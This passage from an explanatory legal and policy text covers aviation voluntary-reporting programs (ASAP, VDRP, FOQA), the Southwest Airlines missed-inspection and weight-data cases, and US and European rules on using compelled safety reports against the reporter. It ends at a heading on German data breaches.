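The committee may not reject a sole-source report for being late. If there is other evidence of the event, the committee may consider the delay and asks whether accepting the report would serve safety. This distinction makes sense because a sole-source report, even a month late, tells the airline something it would never otherwise have learned. A pilot who reports only after hearing that the controller has reported him contributes much less.

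Being the only source does not rescue every report. The committee excludes reports on these grounds:

- **Reckless conduct:** the employee showed a gross disregard for safety or a deliberate indifference to it.
- **Intentional conduct:** the employee knew that the rules prohibited what he was doing.
- **The "Big Five":** the event appears to involve criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification.
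- **Conduct outside the job:** the employee was not acting within the scope of his employment.

ASAP may also exclude a report if the same person has made the same mistake before, with the same underlying cause, and the program accepted the earlier report and gave that person corrective action. It does not exclude a report because there was an accident, so it can protect a pilot in some cases where ASRS cannot.

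The consequences for an excluded report depend on why it was excluded. If the reason is one of the Big Five, the FAA may use the whole report and the committee's interviews as evidence and may send the report to the police, and the company may use the report to discipline the employee. If an investigation clears the employee of those suspicions, the report goes back to the committee, which must accept it if it meets the other criteria.

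For recklessness or an intentional violation outside the Big Five, neither the FAA nor the company may use the report itself. But the inspector may tell his FAA colleagues the date, time, place, flight number, tail number and apparent violation, and they may use those details to open their own investigation. The details are enough to identify which radar recording to request. In the terms of the earlier table, the employee has use immunity but not derivative-use immunity. A pilot who is unsure whether a committee would call his conduct intentional therefore takes a risk by reporting to ASAP that he would not take by reporting to NASA.

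Section 320 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which the FAA reprints in its circular, created a presumption that an individual's voluntary report meets the criteria for acceptance. The committee must still reject a report that does not meet them, and when its members disagree, the FAA inspector still decides. Until the committee has reviewed the report, anyone who circulates it within the company must attach a disclaimer that the committee might reject it.

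The presumption puts the burden on whoever wants to exclude a report, and it lets a company spread a warning before the committee next meets. It does not change the criteria. It probably matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, such as when a captain insists that he misheard a clearance and the recording is too noisy to settle the question. If the committee rejects a report, the statute also withdraws the promise of no enforcement and the protection against public disclosure. Only the FAA's circular then prevents the text of the report from being used against its writer.

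### Four outcomes for one deviation

The captain's position depends on which program he uses and on whether anyone else saw the aircraft at 12,600 feet. For the deliberate case, suppose he climbed the extra 600 feet without permission to get above bumpy cloud.

| What happened | If the controller noticed | If nobody else noticed |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake, no report | The FAA may record a violation and may fine him or suspend his licence. The airline may discipline him. | Nothing happens to him, and nobody outside the cockpit learns of the mistake. |
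| An honest mistake, ASRS report within 10 days | The FAA may record a violation but imposes no fine or suspension if he meets the other conditions. The airline may discipline him. | NASA removes his name, and the FAA has no case against him. |
| An honest mistake, accepted ASAP report | The FAA takes no action and records no violation. He completes any training. The airline may discipline him only on information it obtained independently. | The FAA takes no action. He completes any training. The airline has no independent information to use. |
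| A deliberate deviation, whether or not he reports | The ASRS waiver does not apply, and the committee excludes an ASAP report. The FAA may suspend his licence on the radar evidence. | If he writes to NASA, the FAA does not learn his name. If he files with ASAP, the inspector may pass on the flight details, and the FAA may investigate. |

The first row says "may" because a captain who files nothing could still escape punishment. The FAA's general policy is to use whatever most effectively brings a person back into compliance, which for an experienced captain who set an autopilot wrongly could be a conversation or some training. When the FAA does consider a penalty, it weighs factors such as his experience, his attitude, the foreseeable hazard and anything his employer has already done. The programs replace this uncertainty with a rule he can read in advance.

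The fourth row assumes that the FAA can show what the pilot intended. The FAA is not allowed to read his NASA report to find out, so it would need other evidence, such as a radio recording of him complaining about the bumps.

If he had climbed to avoid another aircraft, the deviation would also have been intentional, but a committee might have accepted his report. FAA rules allow the pilot in command to depart from them as far as an emergency requires. The FAA tells committees to consider whether the deviation was the safest course, and they may accept such a report if the pilot's own carelessness did not cause the emergency.

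The captain is better protected if he files with both programs. Suppose he makes the same mistake again two years later and the committee excludes his second ASAP report as a repeat. The first event produced no finding of violation, so he can still claim the ASRS waiver if he mailed his report to NASA or submitted it on NASA's website within the 10 days. He should not wait for the committee's decision before filing with NASA.

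### The suspensions of 2008

By the end of 2008, more than 70 American operators had nearly 170 ASAPs, according to AeroSafety World. Each program expired after two years unless the airline, the employees' representatives and the FAA all agreed to renew it. Delta's program for pilots had ended in late 2006. In late 2008, the pilots' programs at American, Comair and US Airways also lapsed when they came up for renewal. The lapse at American was the most striking because the airline had invented the program and others had copied it.

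Pilots at American Airlines feared that the airline had begun to punish them for what they reported. NBC DFW reported that their union, the Allied Pilots Association, accused managers of using ASAP to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. The union wanted stronger job protection written into the agreement and rejected any process that "labels our pilots as reckless", because under just culture that label would let the airline punish them.

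American's managers replied that the union was demanding more immunity than the program had ever offered. They wanted to renew the agreement but keep some power to penalize. AeroSafety World describes the same disagreement at all four airlines over whether just culture gives employees who report absolute protection or sometimes allows an airline to penalize a pilot who has admitted a mistake.

The FAA's guidance already favoured the pilots on the main point. Its 2002 circular advised companies not to use ASAP information to start or support discipline, except for the Big Five. But this was only advice, and a pilot who lost his job could not easily tell whether the airline had acted on his report or on separate information. Outsiders could not judge the union's allegation either, since the cases were confidential. Who was right may not have mattered much for reporting, because a pilot decides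 whether to describe his own mistake based on what he expects the airline to do.

Labour relations made agreement harder. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008) noted that the program had ended during contract negotiations. Levin, in *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program*, reported that several safety experts and the acting head of the FAA blamed both companies and unions for letting bargaining interfere with safety. Each side could withhold its signature, so each could use the program as leverage.

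Delta restored its program first, announcing a new agreement with its pilots' union and the FAA on 28 January 2009. The agreement was based on the existing program at Northwest, the airline Delta had merged with three months earlier. Delta Air Lines' *Delta Reinstates Pilot Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) gives the terms only in outline. American followed on 27 March. In Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), William Voss, who led the foundation, was relieved to see "the last big program come back online".

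By then a federal judge had exposed another weakness by upholding an order for Comair to release ASAP reports in litigation over an August 2006 crash. The crew had tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board had died. The judge reasoned that Congress could have made the reports confidential but never had.

Congress has since partly addressed confidentiality. A 2012 provision, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, bars the FAA from releasing certain voluntarily submitted safety information to the public. Section 354 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–63* (2024) extended a related ban to third parties and required the FAA to review and update its disclosure rules to protect ASAP and other programs. These laws cover the FAA and those it shares information with. They do not clearly help an airline that a court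 has ordered to hand over its own copies, and they do not limit what the FAA or an airline may do to a pilot.

The suspensions also started an argument about the two-year renewal. Voss wanted to abolish it because it let any quarrel disrupt a program the industry had come to rely on. Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, thought the problems would probably never have arisen without the renewal. Rory Kay, the safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, disagreed. He told AeroSafety World that the programs depend on trust, and that when new people arrive on either side they have to rebuild it.

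The FAA's 2020 circular largely adopted Voss's position. Programs now continue indefinitely, and the parties review them every two years instead of renewing them. A union can no longer end a program by declining to sign again, but any party may still withdraw at any time and for any reason. If one does, the committee must finish reviewing the reports it already has under the old terms, so a captain who filed a report the day before the withdrawal keeps his protection.

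## What happens when an airline reports its own violation to the FAA?

An airline that finds its own violation, perhaps through an employee's ASAP report or an internal audit, can disclose it to the FAA under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP). If the FAA accepts the disclosure and the airline fixes the problem, the airline pays no fine. Nearly every large US airline uses the program. *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, put participation at 98 percent since 2008.

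One airline in that audit disclosed in 2011 that an aircraft had flown four times with a main battery past its shelf life. An FAA inspector would probably not have found the battery. The airline traced the mistake to its parts-tracking system, which was keeping old parts in stock, and corrected the system. It had reported no similar incident by the time of the audit.

### Five conditions

The current rules are in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), a circular for airlines, repair stations, flight schools and some other certified companies. The FAA accepts a disclosure only if it meets all of these conditions:

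1. The company told the FAA immediately after detecting the violation, within 24 hours at most, and before the FAA learned of it by other means.
2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. The violation does not raise a reasonable question about whether the company is qualified to operate.
4. The company acted immediately, and to the FAA's satisfaction, to stop the conduct.
5. The company has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" with a timetable and a later self-audit to check that it works.

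For the old battery, the fourth condition meant removing it before the aircraft flew again, and the fifth meant repairing the tracking system so that nobody would install another old one.

The first condition keeps a company from waiting to disclose a violation until an inspection is imminent. The FAA ordinarily rejects a disclosure made during an inspection, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident. But it may accept a disclosure if the agency learned of the violation from an ASAP report. Without that exception, a mechanic's honest report could deprive the employer of protection, giving it a reason to discourage such reports. The FAA may also accept a disclosure of a violation it found during an audit that the company had agreed to conduct jointly with the agency.

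In 2008 the second condition required the violation to be "inadvertent". The current wording treats conduct as intentional only if the company knew the rules prohibited it. An airline that deliberately changed its battery schedule, wrongly believing the rules allowed it, might have failed the old test but should pass the new one.

### What the airline gets, and how it can lose it

The airline sends its disclosure to its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees the relevant part of its business. If the inspector accepts it, a senior manager in the same FAA office must agree. The airline then has 10 business days to submit a detailed report, or 30 calendar days if the fix needs more work. In the report, it names up to five root causes and explains why the violation was neither reckless nor intentional. The inspector can send the report back until the proposed fix is good enough. Once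 the airline has carried out the fix and audited the result, the inspector and the manager close the case.

The FAA now takes no action against a company over an accepted disclosure. It used to close accepted disclosures with a warning notice or a letter of correction, according to Sabatini (2008), who testified to Congress as the FAA's head of aviation safety in *Critical Lapses in FAA Safety Oversight of Airlines*. The present rule is close to transactional immunity, but the FAA can reject a disclosure it has already accepted if the airline does not carry out the fix.

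If the FAA rejects a disclosure, it may use the entire disclosure as evidence, unless the reason for rejection was that no violation had occurred. By contrast, when an ASAP committee excludes an employee's report for recklessness, the FAA may not use the report itself. An airline that files 30 hours after discovering a violation therefore depends on the FAA's discretion and may have supplied evidence against itself. A company can at least ask its lawyers before filing whether it meets the conditions, but they have little time to answer if it is to file within 24 hours.

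The FAA usually doesn't reopen a closed case. If the airline with the old battery later found that it had flown with nine other old batteries before its disclosure, the FAA would reopen the case only if the airline had failed to complete the agreed fix. The FAA decides case by case how to treat violations that happen after the fix. Since 2012, a statute has required it to check whether anyone had already disclosed or discovered a violation with the same root cause.

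Like the ASRS waiver, this protection exists only in a circular, not in binding law. It also covers the company better than the staff. The mechanic who fitted the battery gets the benefit of the disclosure only if:

- a deficiency in the company's procedures directly caused his mistake;
- he acted neither intentionally nor recklessly;
- he reported the mistake to the company immediately;
- the company immediately told the FAA about both his violation and its own deficiency.

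If the employee meets all of these conditions, the FAA corrects or warns him instead of seeking a penalty. If he does not, the inspector decides what action to take on his case, even though the company may pay nothing. He would be wise to file his own Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) report.

### Data from the aircraft itself

An airline can also find problems by routinely analysing the data its aircraft record in flight, which might show that its pilots keep approaching one runway too fast. The industry calls this Flight Operational Quality Assurance. It is voluntary, and airlines had reason to hesitate because the analysis could give the FAA a record of the rules their pilots broke.

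The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) created 14 CFR 13.401, which bars the FAA from using data from an approved program in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Programs*, the protection also covers data that other rules already require aircraft to record, if the airline includes that data in the program.

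This rule is unusual because it protects the company and its staff equally. Unlike the VDRP, it is binding law, but it is also narrower. It restricts only the FAA, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot, and it covers only the data, so the FAA can still rely on radar. The exception for deliberate acts does not mention recklessness, so a pilot who flew recklessly without meaning to break a rule seems to keep the protection, unless he committed a crime.

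In exchange, the airline must tell the FAA about dangerous trends and what it is doing about them. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, the proposal that preceded the rule, left the FAA free to use combined data from many flights to write new safety rules or require remedial action. The FAA could therefore change the approach procedure for a runway based on data that it could not use to fine anyone.

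### Correction without a disclosure

The FAA's general policy of correcting honest mistakes, now called the Compliance Program, dates from 2015. It applies to companies as well as pilots, and an inspector can use a "compliance action", such as an agreed change in procedure, even if the inspector found the mistake and nobody disclosed it. The FAA can still impose penalties, particularly for reckless or intentional violations. Also in 2015, the FAA stopped linking voluntary disclosures to its enforcement database.

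The policy makes disclosure less valuable, because the airline may escape a fine by fixing its tracking system even if an inspector finds the old battery first. Disclosing still gives the airline more certainty. The FAA has committed in advance to taking no action on a disclosure that qualifies, whereas how it treats a violation found by an inspector depends partly on the inspector.

In 2023 the FAA issued a notice on how its inspectors decide whether to take enforcement action after a voluntary report. According to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023), the agency hoped to attract more reports from maintenance companies and commercial operators, especially smaller ones such as charter companies.

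Both the disclosure program and the compliance policy rely on an inspector to make sure the violation has stopped and the fix works, but the inspector did neither at Southwest Airlines in 2007.

### The missed inspections at Southwest

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large piece of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for cracks that could cause the same kind of failure. Its September 2004 order required an inspection every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000 flights.

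Southwest missed these inspections on 46 aircraft. The FAA counted 59,791 flights by those aircraft in violation of the order between 18 June 2006 and 14 March 2007, according to Defense Daily.

Southwest discovered the lapse on 14 March and told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline the next day. The FAA requires airlines to ground aircraft in this condition and requires its inspectors to make sure they do. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the inspector instead encouraged Southwest to file a formal disclosure, which would let it avoid a penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March.

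In that disclosure Southwest said it was complying with the order, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft, but it kept flying them without inspecting them. In the eight days after it first told the FAA, the aircraft made 1,451 flights carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect the aircraft, it found that five had the kind of crack the order was meant to catch.

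Two FAA inspectors and some Southwest officials reported that the principal maintenance inspector had knowingly let the flights continue. His contact at the airline, Southwest's regulatory compliance manager, had worked under him at the FAA and had moved from the agency to the airline in two weeks. The manager ran both Southwest's system for complying with FAA safety orders and its voluntary disclosures.

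Another FAA inspector had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance with safety orders as early as 2003, and in 2006 he began urging the FAA to review the whole system, which it had not done since 1999. According to AviationPros' *FAA Blasted on Safety* (2008), inspector Bobby Boutris was watching night maintenance at Midway Airport in Chicago in March 2007 when he saw mechanics repairing a crack in a Southwest fuselage. He found that the aircraft was overdue for inspection and still in service, and later learned that Southwest had already told his supervisor.

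Boutris took the matter to his office manager, who alerted the FAA's regional office. Boutris eventually went to official hotlines as well. By April 2007 the FAA's reviewers had found that the principal maintenance inspector was complicit, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November. Someone also filed an anonymous complaint against one of the whistleblowers. The office manager said the principal maintenance inspector had attributed it to a Southwest representative. Nobody substantiated the complaint, but the FAA took the whistleblower off oversight work for five months while it investigated. It only transferred the principal maintenance inspector to another office.

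On 6 March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million, its largest fine ever, according to CBS News' *Southwest Accused Of Inspection Failures*. Southwest's chief executive, Gary Kelly, defended the airline on television the next day by pointing to its long safety record. In a press release about the interview, Southwest Airlines (2008) called the missed check one of many "routine, redundant, and overlapping inspections".

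Southwest and the FAA settled in March 2009. The airline agreed to pay $7.5 million in three instalments, and another $7.5 million if it did not complete 13 safety improvements, AviationPros reported. The improvements included giving FAA inspectors better access to its maintenance-tracking information and rewriting all of its FAA-approved manuals within a year.

### Which condition failed

Southwest met the first condition by telling the FAA promptly, but it failed the fourth because it did not stop the conduct. If it had grounded the 46 aircraft at once and proposed a convincing fix, it could have paid nothing for almost 60,000 illegal flights. The program allows that outcome, though some passengers would find it hard to accept.

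The flights after 14 March were different because Southwest knew the aircraft were overdue. Sabatini told Congress that the FAA had proposed the fine because Southwest knowingly kept flying them. He also said that no inspector had the authority to permit continued violations, so Southwest could not rely on its inspector's approval.

The FAA also enforced the fifth condition poorly. It kept accepting Southwest's disclosures without making sure that the airline had solved the underlying problem. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, Southwest violated four safety orders a total of eight times between December 2006 and the middle of 2008.

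Southwest was responsible for grounding its aircraft and for the accuracy of its disclosure. The principal maintenance inspector was supposed to enforce the conditions, and he waived the most important one. But the FAA had given him sole power to accept and close disclosures. His office manager did not have to review them and did not realize how serious this one was.

### The charge that regulators get too close

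James Oberstar, who chaired the House committee that investigated the case, thought the problem went far beyond one inspector. He said at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) that a well-meant disclosure program had slid into complacency and a "carrier-favorable cozy relationship". He and the inspector general both criticized the FAA's habit of calling airlines its customers. In 2003, the FAA had announced a "Customer Service Initiative" that defined its customers as the people and companies applying for its services, which left out passengers.

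The argument has some force even if every inspector is honest. An inspector who depends on an airline for information has a reason to keep it happy, and a stronger one if he or she hopes to work there one day. Accepting a disclosure pleases the airline and is easier than building an enforcement case.

Sabatini apologized for the FAA's failures but defended the program. He recalled that airlines used to warn their employees about cooperating with the FAA and corrected any mistakes they found quietly, so nobody else could learn from them. Disclosures and other voluntary reports had since led to improvements in de-icing, airport signs and maintenance procedures. He blamed the Southwest case on people who broke the program's rules, and on a feud between the office manager and the principal maintenance inspector that had left the office dysfunctional.

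The case supports both men to some extent. Southwest found the missed inspections and told the FAA about them, when FAA inspectors had not done 21 key inspections of the airline for at least five years. Southwest might have flown the aircraft for longer if it had no incentive to disclose. But the FAA had the information it needed on 15 March, and the disclosure program let the FAA's inspector process the violation without stopping it.

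The inspector general made eight recommendations in 2008, and the FAA accepted six. Starting in May 2008, a senior airline official had to sign each disclosure, and a manager in the FAA's office had to approve both accepting and closing it. The FAA also agreed to write a rule barring former inspectors, for two years, from representing an airline they had overseen.

The FAA refused to rotate its supervisory inspectors among airlines, arguing that moving families every three years was impractical and would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone. It was also reluctant to set up an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns. It offered an internal reporting process instead, which the inspector general called unacceptable. The FAA now has an Office of Audit and Evaluation with statutory power to investigate such concerns independently.

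### What later investigators found

The DOT Office of Inspector General audited the disclosure program again in 2014, visiting 10 randomly selected airlines and the FAA offices that oversaw them. Managers were now approving disclosures, but often with little information. Of the 110 disclosures sampled, 77 contained no details of any FAA inspection of the fix, and 42 lacked enough information to show that the fix was in place and working. Three airlines had not done the self-audits that the program required.

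The FAA also had trouble spotting repeated violations. A new inspector at one major airline accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before realizing that the FAA had already accepted nine like them. Inspectors at most of the offices relied on memory to notice such patterns, although staff turnover was high. Confidentiality encouraged airlines to report, but it also meant that the FAA did not let inspectors enter anything that identified a disclosure into their other databases. This made it harder to spot repeated violations and to trace whether anyone had checked the repair.

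The inspector general blamed much of this on the online form, which had no section for root causes. The form now has one, but that doesn't ensure that inspectors insist on an answer, and by 2018 the FAA's Southwest office was misusing the program again.

Pilots need to know how much an aircraft weighs and where the load sits, and Southwest was giving its pilots inaccurate figures. The Department of Transportation (2022) sent the results of an investigation by the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation to the agency that handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures. Southwest had disclosed a discrepancy on one flight in February 2018, when the FAA was already investigating the wider problem. The FAA let the airline keep disclosing new errors above 1,500 pounds while it looked for the cause. The FAA also accepted disclosures while the violations continued, and let the airline group repeated events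 under one disclosure.

The arrangement lasted for more than two years. More than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds occurred between March 2018 and July 2019. One FAA inspector told the inspector general's auditors that handling the errors this way would reduce the office's administrative burden. As in 2007, the FAA failed to enforce the condition that the violation stop immediately.

The investigators also found that Southwest's managers and its pilots' union had pressured the FAA's representatives on the airline's ASAP committee to accept reports that did not qualify. Sometimes the committee delayed a difficult case until a more lenient FAA representative was available.

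In January 2020 the FAA proposed fining Southwest $3.92 million for flying 44 aircraft with inaccurate weight data. Southwest paid $200,000 in 2021, and the FAA deferred the rest because of the airline's corrections. Those corrections seem to have worked, since the error rate stayed below 0.5 percent from September 2020 until the data ended in July 2021. The lenient approach eventually produced a fix, but passengers flew on aircraft with unreliable weight figures until then.

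The FAA's disclosure program depends on its general supervision of airline maintenance, which the newest audits examined. *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (Behm, 2026), the acting inspector general's testimony to Congress, summarized two of them. At SkyWest, a regional airline, FAA inspectors did not always follow the agency's guidance on resolving violations, which could leave the airline unsure how serious a problem was. The FAA also had no formal process for handling compliance actions when managers in its SkyWest office changed, which delayed corrections. In the office that oversees United, a third of inspector posts were vacant. The FAA sometimes made up for such shortages by inspecting virtually what inspectors would normally need to see in person.

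FAA inspectors also had trouble getting records from the airlines' safety management systems, which airlines use to track their own hazards. Inspectors have a right to review these records under certain conditions, but airlines are reluctant to hand them over because the law does not categorically protect the records from freedom-of-information requests, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices*. A promise not to fine an airline does little to ease its concern that the records could become public.

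## Can the law compel a report and then punish the reporter with it?

An airline that discloses a violation to the FAA does so voluntarily, but a company that spills oil into an American river or loses its customers' data in Germany can be punished for not reporting it. If the authorities can then use the report to punish the spill or the data breach, the company has been forced to supply evidence against itself. Constitutions and human rights treaties restrict this when the reporter is a person, but they do much less for companies, whose protection depends mostly on what legislators wrote into each reporting law.

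### A driver's duty to stop

In August 1966 California charged a driver named Byers with passing another car without keeping a safe distance, and with failing to stop and give his name and address after the accident that followed. Byers argued that the second charge violated the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which nobody has to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. By stopping, he would have identified himself as the driver who had just broken the law.

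The Supreme Court of California largely agreed. A California appeal court had rejected a similar argument decades earlier, but in 1968 the US Supreme Court let gamblers refuse to register with the tax authorities, because registering created "substantial hazards of self-incrimination". The California judges kept the duty to stop and added a use restriction. Drivers had to identify themselves, but prosecutors could not use that information, or anything it led them to, in a criminal case about the accident.

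The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach 5–4 in *California v. Byers* (1971). Chief Justice Burger and three colleagues saw no serious risk of self-incrimination because every state had a similar law, California's applied to all drivers rather than to a group suspected of crime, and most accidents involve no crime. They also thought that giving a name and address was not testimony. Justice Harlan, who supplied the fifth vote, accepted that Byers ran a real risk of incriminating himself, but upheld the law because the state needed the information for purposes other than prosecution and asked for very little.

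No majority of the justices agreed on the reasoning in *Byers*, so the case is weak support for laws that demand more than a name. A driver who had to explain in writing why he hit the other car would have a much better argument than Byers had, and many safety reports ask for that kind of explanation.

### Why an American company cannot refuse

Companies cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the privilege belongs to people and that a corporation, which exists only because the state allows it to, must open its records to the state. The rule also has a practical basis, because much of the evidence of corporate crime is in the company's own files and prosecutors could seldom prove a case without them.

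The rule holds even for a company that one person owns and runs. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court made such an owner hand over his companies' records even though they might incriminate him. The Court's one concession was that prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had produced the records.

Employees keep their own privilege against self-incrimination when they speak for themselves. An engineer who fears prosecution can therefore decline to write the company's report, but the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Kordel* (1970) that the company must then find someone else who can write it without that risk. The Court did not decide what happens if everyone who knows the facts is at risk, which could easily be the case at a firm with five employees.

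Even for individuals, the privilege covers only criminal punishment. An Oklahoma oil driller named Ward reported a spill into a creek, as the law required, and the Coast Guard fined him $500. He argued that the fine was a criminal penalty. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had labelled the penalty civil and Ward had not produced the very clear proof needed to override that label. A towing company had already lost a similar argument in *United States v. Allied Towing Corporation* (1978), after admitting every spill it had reported.

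The US government can require a company to report its own violation and then use the report to fine or prosecute the company, unless a statute forbids that use.

### Compelled answers in Europe

European law gives individuals more protection. Ernest Saunders ran the brewer Guinness when it took over the drinks company Distillers in 1986. Government inspectors later questioned him nine times about an unlawful scheme to support Guinness's share price, and he could have gone to prison for refusing to answer. Prosecutors read the transcripts to the jury over three days, and the jury convicted him.

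In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that using Saunders's compelled answers against him had made his criminal trial unfair. The ruling applied even though he had never confessed, since neutral statements of fact can also help a prosecutor. The court objected to the use of the answers at trial, not to the questioning itself, so in effect it required use immunity.

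The court held that this protection does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. Prosecutors could therefore use a maintenance log that a mechanic keeps anyway, but a report he writes only because the law requires it looks more like Saunders's answers. The court also tolerates compulsion when a law requires little information. In *O'Halloran and Francis v United Kingdom* (2007), it let Britain require car owners to name the driver of a car caught speeding on camera, for reasons close to Justice Harlan's.

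Saunders was an individual, so his case did not settle what companies may refuse to say. EU law gives companies a limited right to refuse. Under the 1989 *Orkem* judgment on competition law, a company must supply facts and documents even if the European Commission will use them to prove a violation, but it need not give answers that would amount to admitting the violation.

An Italian case tested whether this narrower rule also applied to people. Italy's financial regulator, Consob, fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for repeatedly postponing a hearing and then refusing to answer questions at it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021) that EU law does not let a regulator penalize a person for refusing to give answers that could establish liability for a criminal offence.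 The same applies to an administrative offence if the penalty is criminal in nature, which depends on the nature of the offence, its classification in national law and the severity of the penalty. A heavy fine that American courts would call civil can therefore count as criminal in the EU. The court added that the right to silence does not excuse a refusal to attend a hearing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union left *Orkem* in place for companies and said only that it could not be extended to individuals. The court did not need to decide whether *Orkem* protects companies well enough. DB was also already a suspect when Consob questioned him, whereas a company usually files its first incident report before anyone suspects it of wrongdoing.

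If *Orkem* applies to incident reports, a regulator may ask a company what happened but not whether it broke the law. Questions about causes fall in between. "Our engineer skipped the final test" is a fact, while "our testing was inadequate" comes close to an admission if the law requires adequate testing.

### Oil and chemical spills

American companies cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so their protection depends on the wording of each statute. The Clean Water Act requires the person in charge of a ship or facility to report an oil spill as soon as he knows of it. Failing to do so carries up to five years in prison. Under the current text of *Oil and hazardous substance liability* in the U.S. Code, the notice "shall not be used against any such natural person in any criminal case", except in a prosecution for perjury or for giving a false statement.

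The law used to give broader protection. The version quoted in *Ward* covered "any such person" and barred the use of "information obtained by the exploitation of such notification", which amounts to derivative-use immunity. In *United States v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1972), prosecutors conceded that they had built their case by following up the company's own spill notice. They argued only that a corporate owner was not a person the law protected. The appeals court sided with Mobil, so under that version a company could block a criminal case by reporting promptly.

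Courts tested the limits of that protection after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The captain, Joseph Hazelwood, radioed the Coast Guard that he was aground and leaking oil. Alaska convicted him of negligently discharging oil, but in 1992 a state appeals court overturned the conviction because the state had obtained its evidence as a result of his report. The state's supreme court reversed that decision the next year, reasoning that the authorities would inevitably have discovered the spill without his report. They would almost certainly have noticed a tanker losing millions of gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, but a court that applies the same reasoning to a smaller spill has to guess what an investigator would have found without the report.

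Congress had meanwhile changed the rule through the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It added the word "natural" before "person", which excluded companies from the rule's protection, and deleted the words that covered information obtained by exploiting the notice.

Suppose a supervisor at an oil depot leaves a valve open, and oil runs into a river. He reports the spill at once, and an inspector who comes because of the report collects the camera footage. If prosecutors charge the supervisor, they can't use his report against him, but the statute no longer stops them from using the footage. They can use both the report and the footage against the company. The supervisor or the company may also have to pay an administrative penalty based on the report, up to $125,000 in the statute's text before adjustments for inflation.

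The supervisor could still argue that the Constitution bars prosecutors from using the footage against him. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that when the government compels a witness to testify despite his privilege against self-incrimination, it must give him immunity from the use of his testimony and any evidence derived from it. Prosecutors would cite *Byers* and reply that a routine duty to report does not trigger the privilege. The supervisor's argument gets stronger the more the Coast Guard asks him to explain.

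The Superfund law of 1980, which covers releases of hazardous substances, kept the older, wider wording. Its reporting section (42 U.S.C. 9603) still protects "any such person," and the law defines "person" to include corporations. The section also still bars the use of information obtained by exploiting the notice. In 1986, Congress raised the maximum prison term for a first failure to report from one year to three and made it a crime to submit information known to be false, but it did not change the immunity.

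If the depot's valve had released an industrial solvent onto the ground instead of oil into the river, the company would have had derivative-use immunity in a criminal case. No obvious principle explains the difference. Both laws cover many chemicals, so after a chemical spill into a river, the company and the prosecutor could dispute which rule applies to the call reporting it.

Neither law protects anyone from paying for the clean-up, because that is remedial action. The Superfund law also used that liability to encourage reporting. It gave owners of old waste sites 180 days to report them, and anyone who knowingly failed to report lost the law's defences and its limits on liability.

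### Unsafe products

The Consumer Product Safety Act gives limited protection to those who report safety problems. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about several kinds of problem, including defects that could create a substantial hazard, unreasonable risks of serious injury, and breaches of safety rules or bans. The Act protects only reports under paragraph (2) of the reporting section, which concerns certain breaches of rules and bans. By statute, such a report "may not be used as the basis for criminal prosecution of the reporting person" under one section, 15 U.S.C. 1264, except for offences that require intent to defraud or mislead.

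Section 1264 contains the penalties of the Federal Hazardous Substances Act. The act bans, for example, a toy for toddlers that breaks into pieces small enough to choke on. Selling such a toy can be a crime even if the toymaker didn't know about the problem, so reporting it would come close to a confession. Congress extended the reporting duty to products banned under the act in 2008 and added the protection in the same amendment, probably for this reason.

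A company that reports a heater because its wiring can overheat is reporting a defect, so it does not get this protection. The clause also does not stop the commission from seeking a civil penalty from the toymaker. But the commission's rules let a company report a product while denying that it is defective.

The risk of not reporting is clearer. In 2023 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. They were the first individuals convicted of that offence.

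Manufacturers must also report when one product model has led to at least three settled or successful lawsuits over deaths or grave injuries within a set two-year period. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulations, such a report is not an admission, and officials of the commission and the Department of Justice may use it only to carry out the commission's responsibilities. Those responsibilities include enforcing product safety law, so the restriction may do little to prevent a penalty.

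### Data breaches in Germany

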